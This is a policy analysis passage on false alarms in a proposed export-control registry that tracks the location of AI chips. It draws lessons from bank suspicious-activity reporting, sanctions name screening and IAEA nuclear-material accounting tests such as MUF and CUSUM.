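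From the start, BIS could have staff choose the cause of each chip alert from a fixed list. For years, federal officers monitoring offenders described the cause of each key alert in free text, which made it hard to count how many came from bad reception and how many from tampering. GAO reports that by December 2025 the courts had begun moving districts to a new system in which officers must choose the cause of each tamper alert from a fixed list. BIS's list could include power failure, network fault, repair, unreported move, confirmed diversion and unknown. After a few months, it would give BIS its first measured false-alarm rate, provided that staff chose "unknown" when they didn't know the cause and didn't pick "network fault" just to close a case.

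Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, companies would probably do much of this sorting before BIS saw an alert. A chipmaker or exporter has a commercial reason to accept a good customer's explanation, so BIS should recheck a random sample of the alerts that companies close.

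## Suspicious-activity reports in banking

US banks already sort alerts on the government's behalf. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, they must monitor customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that stores the reports for investigators. The government can fine a bank for failing to file a report, but not for filing an unnecessary one. Critics have long argued that banks therefore report too much, and a duty to report failed location checks could also lead to over-reporting.

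### From alert to report

Since 1996 banks have used a form called the suspicious activity report (SAR). GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) divides the reporting process into five stages. Software or an employee notices something unusual, such as a run of cash deposits just under $10,000. Staff review the alert. If they can't explain the activity, the bank decides whether to report it. If it does, it writes and files the SAR, then keeps watching the account. Banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that, for example, the money comes from crime.

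A bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious-activity report after it detects the suspicious activity, or 60 if it can't yet name a suspect. It must keep the report secret from the customer. In September 2026, regulators confirmed that a bank may still discuss the underlying facts with the customer (Sanneh, 2026, *Agencies clarify banks may contact customers tied to SARs*).

Banks also file a currency transaction report, which takes no judgment, on almost every cash transaction above $10,000. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains that the government added SARs because criminals knew the $10,000 rule and split their deposits to stay under it. The definition of "suspicious" is deliberately vague so that criminals can't work around it.

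Financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). SAR filings were up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million SARs for calendar 2025, a record and 8% more than the year before. The three-month difference in dates can't explain a gap of 700,000, so the two sources evidently count different things, and their figures shouldn't be combined to calculate a trend.

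Complaints about false alarms in banking often confuse two stages. First, bank staff close most alerts, and the government never sees them. Second, investigators may not use a suspicious-activity report (SAR) that a bank files. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 large banks, happens to give a figure of 4% for each stage. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked law-enforcement inquiries, the median bank received follow-up inquiries on 4% of its SARs.

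Neither figure measures precision, because one SAR can cover several alerts and a bank may close an alert about real laundering. The follow-up figure is a median across only the banks that recorded inquiries, so a small bank counts as much as a giant one. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, later said that only about 4% of the 640,000 SARs led to any follow-up, but the survey did not establish that.

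### How investigators use the reports

Government figures suggest much wider use, though they measure different things. GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and 57% responded. It estimated that 72% of those who conducted investigations from 2015 through 2018 had used Bank Secrecy Act reports, which include SARs and currency transaction reports. At least 74% of users said they had no other source for the information or only a less efficient one. The FBI searches every report electronically, and FinCEN told GAO that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs by December 2019.

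FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025. Of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service opened that year, 11.7% began with a Bank Secrecy Act report, and 89.3% of those began with a SAR, so SARs started 10.4% of investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), which argues that the reports are losing value, wrongly attributes the whole 11.7% to SARs.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
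|---|---|---|
| 4% | SARs filed as a share of alerts reviewed, 19 banks, 2017 | Bank Policy Institute |
| 4% | SARs that drew an inquiry to the bank, median of banks that kept records | Bank Policy Institute |
| At least 60% | SARs that an agency had reviewed by December 2019 | GAO |
| 100% | SARs that the FBI searches electronically | GAO |
| 10.4% | New IRS criminal investigations that began with a SAR, fiscal 2025 | Calculated from FinCEN |

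An investigator can use a SAR without ever contacting the bank, so a lack of follow-up does not prove that the report was useless. The FBI runs a monthly search that matches new reports to open cases and emails the results to agents. An agent might learn of a suspect's second bank account this way and get the account records from somewhere else. Reports can also help investigators end or narrow an investigation, and GAO estimated that 61% of the investigators who used reports found relevant ones for this purpose at least occasionally. Prosecutors may not know that a SAR started their case, because secrecy rules can keep the report out of the file they receive.

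But a search or a review doesn't prove that a report was useful either. FinCEN's 60% would include a SAR that an agent opened and learned nothing from. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 database users, 91% of those who searched the reports called the information valuable, but FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. Response rates for earlier FinCEN surveys were 2% to 10%, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). People who like the database are probably also more willing to answer questions about it.

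Data linking reports to the results of cases would be better evidence, but nobody collects it across the government. The Justice Department told GAO in 2024 that a task-force program was building a database that could provide some of it, but the department shut the program down in 2025.

Banks' figures on their own burden need similar care, since banks would benefit from lighter rules. The Bank Policy Institute found that banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each SAR, while FinCEN estimates 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The 15 banks surveyed file more than 550,000 SARs a year, which would take about 11.8 million hours by the first figure and 1.1 million by the second. Part of the gap arises because the Bank Policy Institute counted the time staff spend producing and reviewing a report and overseeing the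 process, as well as the mechanical work of submitting and storing it. All 15 banks had at least $100 billion in assets, so their average may not apply to a small credit union.

GAO, which has no such interest, estimated what each of 11 banks spent in total to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. The amounts ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. They were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. GAO did not choose the banks to be representative.

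### The "crying wolf" model

Defensive reporting means filing a report mainly to avoid blame, whether or not the activity looks suspicious. Greg Baer, testifying for the banking industry in 2018, told senators that compliance officers had strong reasons to file as many SARs as possible, because high numbers made a bank look diligent (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). Takáts had already built a mathematical model of how such reporting can destroy the value of the reports.

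In the model, a bank handles a transaction that may be money laundering. If the bank pays to monitor the transaction, it gets a clue about whether it is laundering, but the clue is sometimes wrong. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not the clue, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent transaction.

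Suppose 100 of 10,000 transactions are laundering, and the clue is right 90% of the time. (These numbers and those that follow are invented to illustrate the model.) The clue makes 1,080 transactions look suspicious, of which 90 are laundering. The other 8,920 look innocent, but 10 of them are laundering.

If the bank reports only suspicious transactions, 8.3% of reported transactions are laundering, compared with 0.11% of unreported ones. The government can therefore concentrate on the reports. In Takáts's model, the government does best when its chance of discovering laundering in a transaction is proportional to the chance that the transaction is laundering. If it discovers 1% of the unreported laundering, it should discover about 74% of the reported laundering, which means it catches about 67 of the 100 cases.

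The size of the fine determines whether the bank stays selective. When a transaction looks innocent, the bank will still report it if

q × i × F > c

where q is the chance that an innocent-looking transaction is laundering, i is the chance that the government discovers it without a report, F is the fine, and c is the cost of filing. Here q is 0.11% and i is 1%. If filing costs $50, any fine above about $4.5 million makes it cheaper to report everything.

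Once the bank reports all 10,000 transactions, the reports no longer help the government identify laundering, because only 1% of the reported transactions involve it. The government's best plan is then to discover about 9% of cases, which means catching nine launderers instead of 67. Even if it kept spending as much as before, it would catch only about 24, given the model's assumption that doubling the chance of discovery quadruples the cost.

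A fine can also be too small. If monitoring costs $10 per transaction, a fine below about $171,000 won't persuade the bank to monitor at all. As fines rise from zero, the number of launderers caught first goes up and then falls back to where it started, which Takáts calls the "Information Laffer curve". Very high fines leave society worse off than no fines, because the bank pays for monitoring and reports that help nobody. (Real fines usually punish a pattern of failures, so these amounts can't be compared with them directly.)

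Takáts therefore proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. The fee would discourage banks from reporting transactions that look innocent, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole. He also suggests a period without fines for banks that report well.

The fee matters most when filing is cheap. If automation cut the cost of filing from $50 to $1, the bank would report everything once the fine exceeded about $89,000, but it wouldn't monitor unless the fine was at least $112,000. No fine could therefore make it both monitor and report selectively. With a $10 fee, any fine between about $124,000 and $981,000 would make it do both.

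Takáts supports the model with US data up to 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and by about 45,000 a year after. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the model but doesn't prove it, since prosecutors may have brought fewer cases for other reasons, such as investigators moving to terrorism cases.

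A later study of Italian banks gives some reason for doubt. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that had been inspected with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then took some kind of action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks can therefore produce useful reports as well as defensive ones, as the model predicts when the pressure starts out low.

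The model also assumes that a report is only a yes or no. A real SAR includes a written account, and the FBI can search millions of them for a name. Defensive reports make the useful ones harder to find but are unlikely to destroy all the information.

### Lighter rules since 2025

On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators tried to reduce needless work on suspicious activity reports (SARs). FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) states that banks need not file a SAR merely because a transaction is close to $10,000. Banks also don't have to conduct a separate review of a customer after filing a SAR, or record why they decided not to file one.

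The guidance changed no law, and one of its answers corrects a long-standing misunderstanding. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and people came to treat the suggestion as a duty to review the customer again after every SAR. BIS could easily cause the same problem if it offered chip companies an informal "best practice" and its staff then enforced it.

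In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programs. FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. Under the proposal, regulators would take major action only for significant or systemic failures and give FinCEN 30 days' notice first, the law firm Pillsbury explains. They would also give banks credit for providing "highly useful information", according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*.

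This resembles Takáts's call for lower fines, though these summaries mention no fee for reports. The reform was still a proposal in late October 2026, and Haque (2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*. If FinCEN adopts the reform, it would take effect 12 months after the final rule.

Nobody has yet published measurements of either change's effect. Fiscal 2025 ended nine days before the October guidance, and the record for calendar 2025 covers fewer than 12 weeks after it.

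### A reporting duty for chips

Companies under the proposed chip-reporting clause would have much the same incentives as banks. Failing to file a required report would be an export violation, while filing an unnecessary one could take almost no work, because the software that records a failed check could also send the report. Finding out why a chip went silent takes much more work. In Takáts's model, when filing is cheap and checking is expensive, sometimes no fine works.

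A fee for each report would discourage careless filing, but it would also charge honest owners for reports caused by bad networks, and a small exporter might decide not to report at all. Requiring a person at the company to state what they checked, what they found and how likely they think diversion is would be better. The time this takes would discourage defensive reports much as a fee does, and BIS would learn something from the answers. One statement should cover a whole incident.

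BIS should also reconsider its penalties as its enforcement capacity grows. In the model, a bank worries about the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If BIS hires the extra enforcement agents it has asked for and finds more diversions on its own, the same penalty will put more pressure on companies to report everything.

A company can't learn which of its reports are useful unless someone tells it, and banks mostly don't find out. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) quotes GAO's finding that FinCEN can't give banks comprehensive feedback because agencies largely don't record how they use the reports. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* adds that people judge a SAR's quality at filing, by things like clear writing and correctly checked boxes, rather than by whether it helped an investigation. FinCEN runs a voluntary program, FinCEN Exchange, where officials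 and banks discuss particular threats, but a bank can't learn from these general discussions which of its thousands of reports were useful.

BIS could avoid this by telling the company that filed a report what the incident turned out to be. If a chipmaker learned that none of its last 200 reports about expired certificates involved diversion, it could fix its certificate warnings and spend more time on chips that go silent without explanation. BIS would need to withhold details of active investigations, because an employee might pass them on to a friend at a reseller.

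**Combining weak reports.** Reports that mean little separately can reveal a pattern together. In August 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of reports on suspected human smuggling, most of them from businesses such as money transmitters. It found that 59% of these businesses' reports were filed partly because the sender and recipient had no verifiable family connection. That is weak evidence, because people often send money to friends. But the reports also described payments to places along common migration routes, and together they showed investigators where to look. No single bank could have seen the full pattern, since 29,266 smuggling-related reports were filed in 2024 and 11,018 in 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN* (2026).

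Large cases can draw on hundreds of reports. The 37 prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's 2025 law enforcement awards involved 16,172 Bank Secrecy Act reports, an average of about 437 each. These cases were unusually successful, so the average would be lower for other prosecutions.

Weak reports about chips could be useful in the same way if BIS can link them. Each report would need to list, in a standard format, the chip's serial number, the site, and every known buyer and reseller. If one exporter writes a reseller's name in English and another writes it in Chinese, BIS may not notice that both are reporting the same firm.

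Collecting weak reports conflicts somewhat with discouraging defensive ones, and banking partly resolves this by having two kinds of report. Investigators looked at only about 5.4% of currency transaction reports in FinCEN's portal from 2014 through 2023, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), a summary of a GAO study. Yet 66.8% of the investigations that IRS criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025 had a main suspect with at least one such report on file. A database can therefore be relevant to many cases even when nobody reads most of it, though these figures don't show that the reports helped.

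Companies could likewise send BIS an automatic record of every failed check, and a written report only when they had looked into an incident and couldn't explain it. Investigators would read the written reports and search the automatic records by computer for connections. The penalty for a missing automatic record could be small, since the cause would usually be a software fault.

### How chips differ from bank transactions

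It is much easier to establish where a chip is than whether a payment is money laundering. Whether money is dirty depends on where it came from and what people intended, which a bank may never learn. When a chip goes silent, a company can ask the owner to switch it on and show it on a live video call, and can check its cryptographic identity. Many alerts could end with proof of the chip's location, and BIS could check a sample of the results with site visits.

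Takáts assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew when it decided not to report, so the government fines it according to how things turned out. But chip companies can keep the reply times, repair tickets and messages to the owner. BIS could then penalize a company that closed an alert without checking, and spare one that checked properly but was fooled by a smuggler. A company that could protect itself by checking would have less reason to report everything.

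These advantages mostly disappear when a chip stays in place but serves a prohibited user, because investigators must find out who is renting it and who controls that customer. Such cases closely resemble money laundering, and companies would have the same reason as banks to report defensively.

There are also far fewer chip owners than bank customers. The 19 banks in the 2018 survey had about 2.36 million customers they considered high-risk. If the illustrative fleet of 3 million exported chips had an average of 100 chips per owner, there would be 30,000 owners. BIS could keep a history of each owner and learn, for example, that the chips at a particular site go silent whenever a storm cuts the power.

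Fewer companies would file chip reports, too. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send FinCEN reports of some kind, though the 10 largest filers of SARs filed about 45% of them in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. Chip reports could be far more concentrated, since Nvidia designs most of the chips. BIS could agree on standards with a handful of companies and give each of them detailed feedback. But if Nvidia's lawyers decided to report every silent chip immediately, the number of reports could multiply quickly. BIS would have to handle them largely alone, whereas 464 agencies can search FinCEN's database.

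## False matches in screening buyers against restricted-party lists

Banks compare their customers' names with government lists of people and companies under sanctions or trade restrictions, and exporters run the same check before they ship controlled chips. Many matches are false because innocent companies often have names similar to those of listed ones. A chip registry holds names and serial numbers, so it can raise the same kind of false alarm even when every location measurement is correct.

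### Whom exporters screen

A careful exporter selling a single server screens the buyer, the company that will use the server, any reseller or freight company in between, the bank that pays, and the delivery address. The US government keeps about a dozen relevant lists. The International Trade Administration combines them into one searchable file, the *Consolidated Screening List*, and updates it every day.

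The consequences of a match depend on the list. Besides the Entity List and the Unverified List, BIS keeps a Denied Persons List and a Military End User List. The first names people and companies that have lost their export privileges, and the second names those that can receive certain products only under a license. The State Department lists violators of arms-export and nonproliferation rules. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US financial sanctions, keeps the Treasury's lists.

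A match in the combined file is not conclusive, so the exporter should investigate it and check the official version of the list before going ahead.

### Similarity scores and cutoffs

An exact search would miss a listed company if the exporter's records had one letter of its name wrong. Screening software therefore often uses approximate, or "fuzzy", matching. The software gives each pair of names a similarity score and raises an alert when the score reaches a cutoff.

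One common method counts the edits needed to turn one name into the other. Stuart Ridgway of the International Trade Administration explained it with the word "star", which is one edit away from "stir" (a substitution), "stars" (an insertion), "tar" (a deletion) and "tsar" (a swap). Software can turn the count into a score like this:

score = 1 − (edits / length of the longer name)

Other methods compare how names sound, as OFAC's search tool does. On the data company LexisNexis's help page *OFAC & Other Watch Lists Search*, "Bin Laden, Usama" scores 0.935 against "Bin Laden, Osama", above the default cutoff of 0.84.

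Chinese company names are harder to screen. Suppose BIS had listed a company called 华信, or Huaxin Technology. The name is ordinary in China, and the listing is invented. The table uses the formula above, ignoring capitalization.

| Name in the exporter's records | Whose name it is | Edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huaxin Technology | Listed company | 0 | 100% |
| Huaxin Technology | Unrelated company, 华新 in Chinese | 0 | 100% |
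| Hua Xin Technology | Listed company, with a space | 1 | 94% |
| Huaxing Technology | Unrelated company | 1 | 94% |
| Huayin Technology | Unrelated company | 1 | 94% |
| Huahsin Technology | Listed company, in an older romanization | 2 | 89% |
| Haixin Technology | Unrelated company | 2 | 88% |
| Jiaxin Technology | Unrelated company | 2 | 88% |
| Wah Shun Technology | Listed company, in a Hong Kong spelling | 6 | 68% |

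A cutoff of 95% catches one of the listed company's four spellings and one unrelated company. A cutoff of 85% catches three of the spellings and all five unrelated companies. To catch the Hong Kong spelling as well, the exporter would have to lower the cutoff to 68%, which would make the check almost useless. The word "Technology" and the space before it make up 11 of the 17 characters, so any company with a six-letter name followed by "Technology" scores at least 65%, and over 70% if just one of the six letters is in the right place.

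The exporter could set the software to ignore generic words. "Haixin" would then score only 67% against "Huaxin", but "Wah Shun" would fall to 25%, too low for any sensible cutoff to catch. To match that name, the exporter would need a list of the company's other names, or its name in Chinese characters, which would also show that 华新 is a different company. OFAC publishes some names in their original scripts.

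### Measured error rates

Vendors of screening software often quote very high rates of false matches. Sayari (2026), for example, describes a large US bank whose analysts spent up to 95% of their time clearing false matches, but gives no supporting data. The figure also measures staff time, not the share of matches that are false.

Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, ran a controlled test at the Federal Reserve Board. They paired each of 260 organization names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists with an easy and a hard true match and an easy and a hard non-match. For "Havin Bank Limited", the hard match was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the hard non-match was "Haven Banking Co." Conventional methods gave hard matches and hard non-matches similar scores on average. As the cutoff rose from 80% to 95%, a larger share of the flagged pairs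 were true matches, but the methods missed many more true matches.

Large language models raised 92% fewer false matches than the best conventional method and found 11% more true ones. However, they took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons that conventional software finished in seven milliseconds. The delay matters for a payment system but hardly at all for a company selling servers. Allen and Hatfield cut the time by 45%, with no loss of accuracy, by sending only the uncertain pairs to a language model.

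These results may not hold for chip buyers. Half of the test pairs were true matches, but an exporter will rarely screen a listed company, so most of its alerts could still be false. All the names came from ten Western countries, and Allen and Hatfield warn that standardizing abbreviations and spellings works less well for names transliterated from Chinese or Arabic.

TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies, cut the false-positive rate of its name-screening system from about 5% to about 0.5%, partly by requiring names to match exactly (*Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC*, Ninth Circuit, 2020). The system screened American consumers rather than foreign companies, and no chip exporter appears to have published a comparable figure.

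### Sergio Ramirez's credit report

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to buy a car. The salesman refused to sell to him, saying he was on "a terrorist list". TransUnion had added an alert to his credit report after software compared only his first and last names with OFAC's list.

The software had found two listed men. One was born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s, while Ramirez was born in 1976. All these dates were on the credit report, but the salesman would not look into it further. Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name, and he canceled a family vacation abroad.

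Over seven months, TransUnion told 8,185 people, including Ramirez, that their names were potential matches. It couldn't show that any alert it had sold was correct. A jury awarded the group about $60 million, which the appeals court reduced. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered which of these people could sue. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the Court found that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to third parties had suffered a concrete harm, but the other 6,332 had not shown one.

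The same distinction is useful for chip alerts. A false match that stays in BIS's queue wastes an investigator's time, but one that reaches a supplier could lead it to withhold an innocent data center's next delivery.

Comparing birth dates would have prevented most of the harm. If birth years were spread evenly over 50 years, checking the year alone would remove about 98% of such false matches, because only about one innocent namesake in 50 would share the listed person's birth year. In 2010, another appeals court had suggested comparing birth dates in an earlier case against TransUnion. The company already used a second identifier for tax liens and bankruptcies.

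An official registration number is usually the best second identifier for companies. An address is weaker because many businesses can share one. OFAC warns that even an exact address match may not be enough on its own.

### When the owner is on the list but the buyer isn't

A name search can't find a restricted buyer whose own name isn't on any list. OFAC's "50 Percent Rule" extends sanctions on listed parties to any company in which they own at least half, directly or indirectly, alone or together.

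BIS adopted a similar "Affiliates Rule" in September 2025. It covered companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List or Military End User List, among others, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The rule added together the stakes of several listed owners (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), so a buyer would be restricted if one listed company owned 30% of it and another owned 20%. Restrictions could also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owned half of a holding company that owned half of the buyer, the buyer would be restricted too, even though the listed company's effective stake was only a quarter.

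The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension was due to end a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues it through January 10, 2027. As of December 5, 2026, the rule was set to return after that date unless BIS acted again.

Chip exporters have to trace ownership in the meantime anyway. Since November 19, 2026, they have needed a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries also exempts certain buyers with a US-headquartered parent, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*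 (2026) explains.

Each owner is another name to screen. If a buyer has four shareholders, and each of those has four shareholders of its own, the exporter has 21 names to check instead of one. If each name has a 1% chance of a false match, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false match is about 19% (1 − 0.99^21).

Screening is also likely to miss restricted buyers, because owners can conceal their identities. Kondi examined the ownership of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and concluded that its ultimate owners "may" have ties to China. An exporter that wants to complete a sale is unlikely to learn more from a name search. Avellar and Grunewald recommend specialized software that searches corporate filings for concealed links. They rate such checks as moderately effective, and suitable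 for screening buyers before export but not for monitoring them afterwards.

### Clearing a match

OFAC revised its advice on possible matches on September 9, 2026. A company should first find out which list produced the alert, and contact the agency responsible if the list isn't OFAC's. It should then compare everything it knows about its customer with the full entry, including aliases, nationality, address and registration number. If it knows too little, it should ask the customer for documents. A company that can reasonably conclude the match is false may go ahead with the transaction.

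The earlier version told companies to phone OFAC if they found several similarities. OFAC now says it does not confirm whether a match is true, so companies must make that decision themselves and keep records of how they made it.

Those records can save a lot of repeated work. The earlier illustration of 3 million exported chips had 30,000 owners. At TransUnion's lower rate of 0.5%, screening every owner once would produce 150 false matches. If software screened the owners every day and staff reviewed each match afresh, staff would have to clear 54,750 matches a year, nearly all of them repeats. Many companies therefore keep a "false hit list" of customers they have already cleared, so their software stops raising alerts about them.

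OFAC's 2015 *False Hit Lists Guidance* accepts the use of false hit lists but warns that a clearance can go out of date. It suggests reviewing an entry when a customer's owner or address changes, a similar name is added to the sanctions list, or the sanctions rules change. Steptoe's *OFAC Finding of Sanctions Violation Prompts Guidance on False Hit Lists* describes a bank that left a customer on its false hit list after the sanctions rules on carpet imports changed. The software therefore raised no alerts, and the bank kept processing the customer's transfers. OFAC found a violation but did not fine the bank.

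### Identity errors in a chip registry

Mistakes about where a chip is (location errors) need different remedies from mistakes about which chip it is or who holds it (identity errors). If a slow route makes a chip in Tokyo look as if it might be in Shanghai, a closer landmark server may solve the problem. If the chip's owner has changed its name and the registry still has the old one, more pings will only confirm that the chip is in Tokyo, so someone has to check company records.

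A renamed subsidiary is fairly easy to recognize if the registry includes its registration number, since a company normally keeps that number when it changes its name. The number also helps expose a smuggler who claims that a new shell company is the old buyer under another name.

An alert about a new owner needs more care, because it may be right even though the chip hasn't moved. If a Chinese group buys a Malaysian data-center company, every chip can pass its location check on the day the company's legal status changes. BIS should therefore not let a passed location check clear an ownership alert. The registry should screen the new owner and reopen any earlier clearance, as OFAC advises banks to do.

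A single mistyped serial number can cause more than one false alert. Suppose a clerk gets one digit wrong when registering a chip in Kuala Lumpur. If no chip has the mistyped number, the registry will list a silent chip that doesn't exist, and the real chip will reply but appear unregistered. If the mistyped number belongs to a chip in Frankfurt, that chip's next reply will seem to contradict the registry, and investigators may think someone has moved it from Malaysia to Germany.

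Approximate matching is risky for serial numbers. Two company names that differ by one letter may well belong to the same company, but manufacturers often number products in sequence, so two serial numbers that differ by one digit will usually belong to different chips. Software could still flag a possible typo when a silent entry and an unregistered chip come from the same order and have nearly the same number. Staff would then confirm it by comparing the chip's attestation with the chipmaker's production records. Filling the registry directly from those records would be better still, because nobody would have to type the numbers.

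## Diversion hidden among expected false alarms

On any given day, some lawful chips will be silent for reasons nobody has recorded yet. An agency can't open a case on each one, so it will come to accept a certain number as normal. If a large site usually has about 100 silent chips and the diversion of 20 others raises the number to 120, the increase may look like ordinary daily variation.

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem since the 1960s. A plant that processes plutonium can't measure it perfectly, so its books never quite balance, and someone could hide a theft in the difference.

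### Material unaccounted for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors compare the amount that should be at a plant, according to the plant's records, with the amount that is measurably there. The IAEA (2022) calls the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

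If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and measures 108 kg at the end, its MUF is 2 kg. Someone may have taken the 2 kg, or the measurements may have been slightly off.

Measurement error has a random part and a systematic part. Random error changes from one measurement to the next, so it tends to average out. Systematic error, such as that of a badly calibrated scale, stays the same when staff repeat the measurement. Inspectors combine the errors in all four terms into a standard deviation for MUF, written σ, and raise an alarm if MUF exceeds a chosen multiple of σ.

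The false-alarm probability is the chance that the test indicates a loss when no diversion has occurred. The IAEA generally keeps it small and gives 1% as an example. The detection probability is the chance that the test identifies a real diversion. IAEA inspectors commonly aim for 20%, 50% or 90% when they decide how many items to check. The loss they most want to find is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive (8 kg for plutonium).

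At plants that reprocess plutonium, the IAEA expects σ to be about 1% of the material in the balance. The table shows what that means for an 8 kg loss, assuming a 1% false-alarm probability and normally distributed errors.

| Plutonium handled between stocktakings | σ | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 95% |
| 400 kg | 4 kg | 37% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 9% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 1.3% |

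Operators at the largest plant measure plutonium as carefully as those at the smallest, but 1% of the largest plant's plutonium is enough for ten bombs. An 8 kg theft there raises the chance that the plant's test triggers an alarm only slightly above the false alarm rate.

### An inspector's calculation for 10,000 chips

The same arithmetic applies to a count of silent chips. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and each has a 1% chance of being silent on a given day for a lawful reason. (All the figures for chips here are invented.) The expected count is 100. If the chips fail independently, the standard deviation is

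√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

An inspector who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm sets the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above the average, at about 116 silent chips. If 20 more chips go missing, the expected count rises to 120, and the chance that the actual count passes 116 is about 64%. With the IAEA's stricter 1% false-alarm rate, the alarm level would be 123 and the chance of detection would fall to 37%.

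But chips often fail together, such as when a power cut cuts off every chip in a hall. If they go silent in groups of about 36, the average is still 100 but the standard deviation is about 60.

| Standard deviation | Alarm level | Chance of detecting 20 missing chips | Chance of detecting 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 116 | 64% | Nearly 100% |
| 60 | 199 | 10% | 95% |

A 10% chance of detection is poor, since the test raises an alarm 5% of the time even when no chips are missing. The 10% figure is also rough, because a count made up of a few large outages doesn't follow a normal curve closely. But the count mainly fails to reveal small losses. Even the noisier test would usually catch the loss of 200 chips, the size of order that one Chinese seller described.

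Detecting diversion from a rise in silent chips also depends on knowing the normal rate precisely. If an agency assumes that 1% of lawful chips are silent but the true rate is 1.2%, a site with 10,000 chips will average 120 silent chips a day instead of the expected 100, even with nothing missing. Overestimating the rate is worse. An agency that calculates it from last year's silent chips will include any chips diverted that year, and will then treat the same level of loss as normal. Measuring the rate in a trial on chips with confirmed locations would avoid this.

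### Slow losses and cumulative tests

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity disappears at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up to a significant quantity. More frequent stocktaking helps detect abrupt diversion. If the largest plant in the table took stock every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg, and σ would fall to 6.7 kg. But an 8 kg loss spread evenly over the year would be only 0.67 kg a month, a tenth of σ, and no monthly test could reliably find it.

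Inspectors therefore also add up MUF over several periods. The total from a steady loss grows in proportion to time, while the random error in the sum grows only with the square root of time. After 100 periods, the total loss is 100 times as large and the random error 10 times as large. Systematic error grows as fast as the loss, so adding up periods doesn't help against a badly calibrated scale or a wrong estimate of how many chips are normally silent.

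A common refinement is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. Suppose a group of data centers normally has 10 new unexplained silences a week, and the inspector wants to notice if the average rises to 12. Each week the inspector updates a running score:

new score = old score + this week's count − 11

If the result is below zero, the score resets to zero. In normal weeks the score tends to fall because the average count is below 11. If two chips are diverted every week, the score rises by about one a week.

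If silences are independent and the alarm is set at a score of 18, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every five years. It detects the loss of two extra chips a week after about 16 weeks, when roughly 32 chips have gone. A simple weekly alarm at 20 silences has a similar false-alarm rate but takes about 47 weeks, by which time 94 chips have gone. The CUSUM is faster because it adds up the excess over a run of slightly high weeks, none of which would trigger the weekly alarm alone. Clustered failures would cause extra false alarms in the CUSUM too, so the inspector should enter each confirmed outage as a single event.

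### What a serial number adds

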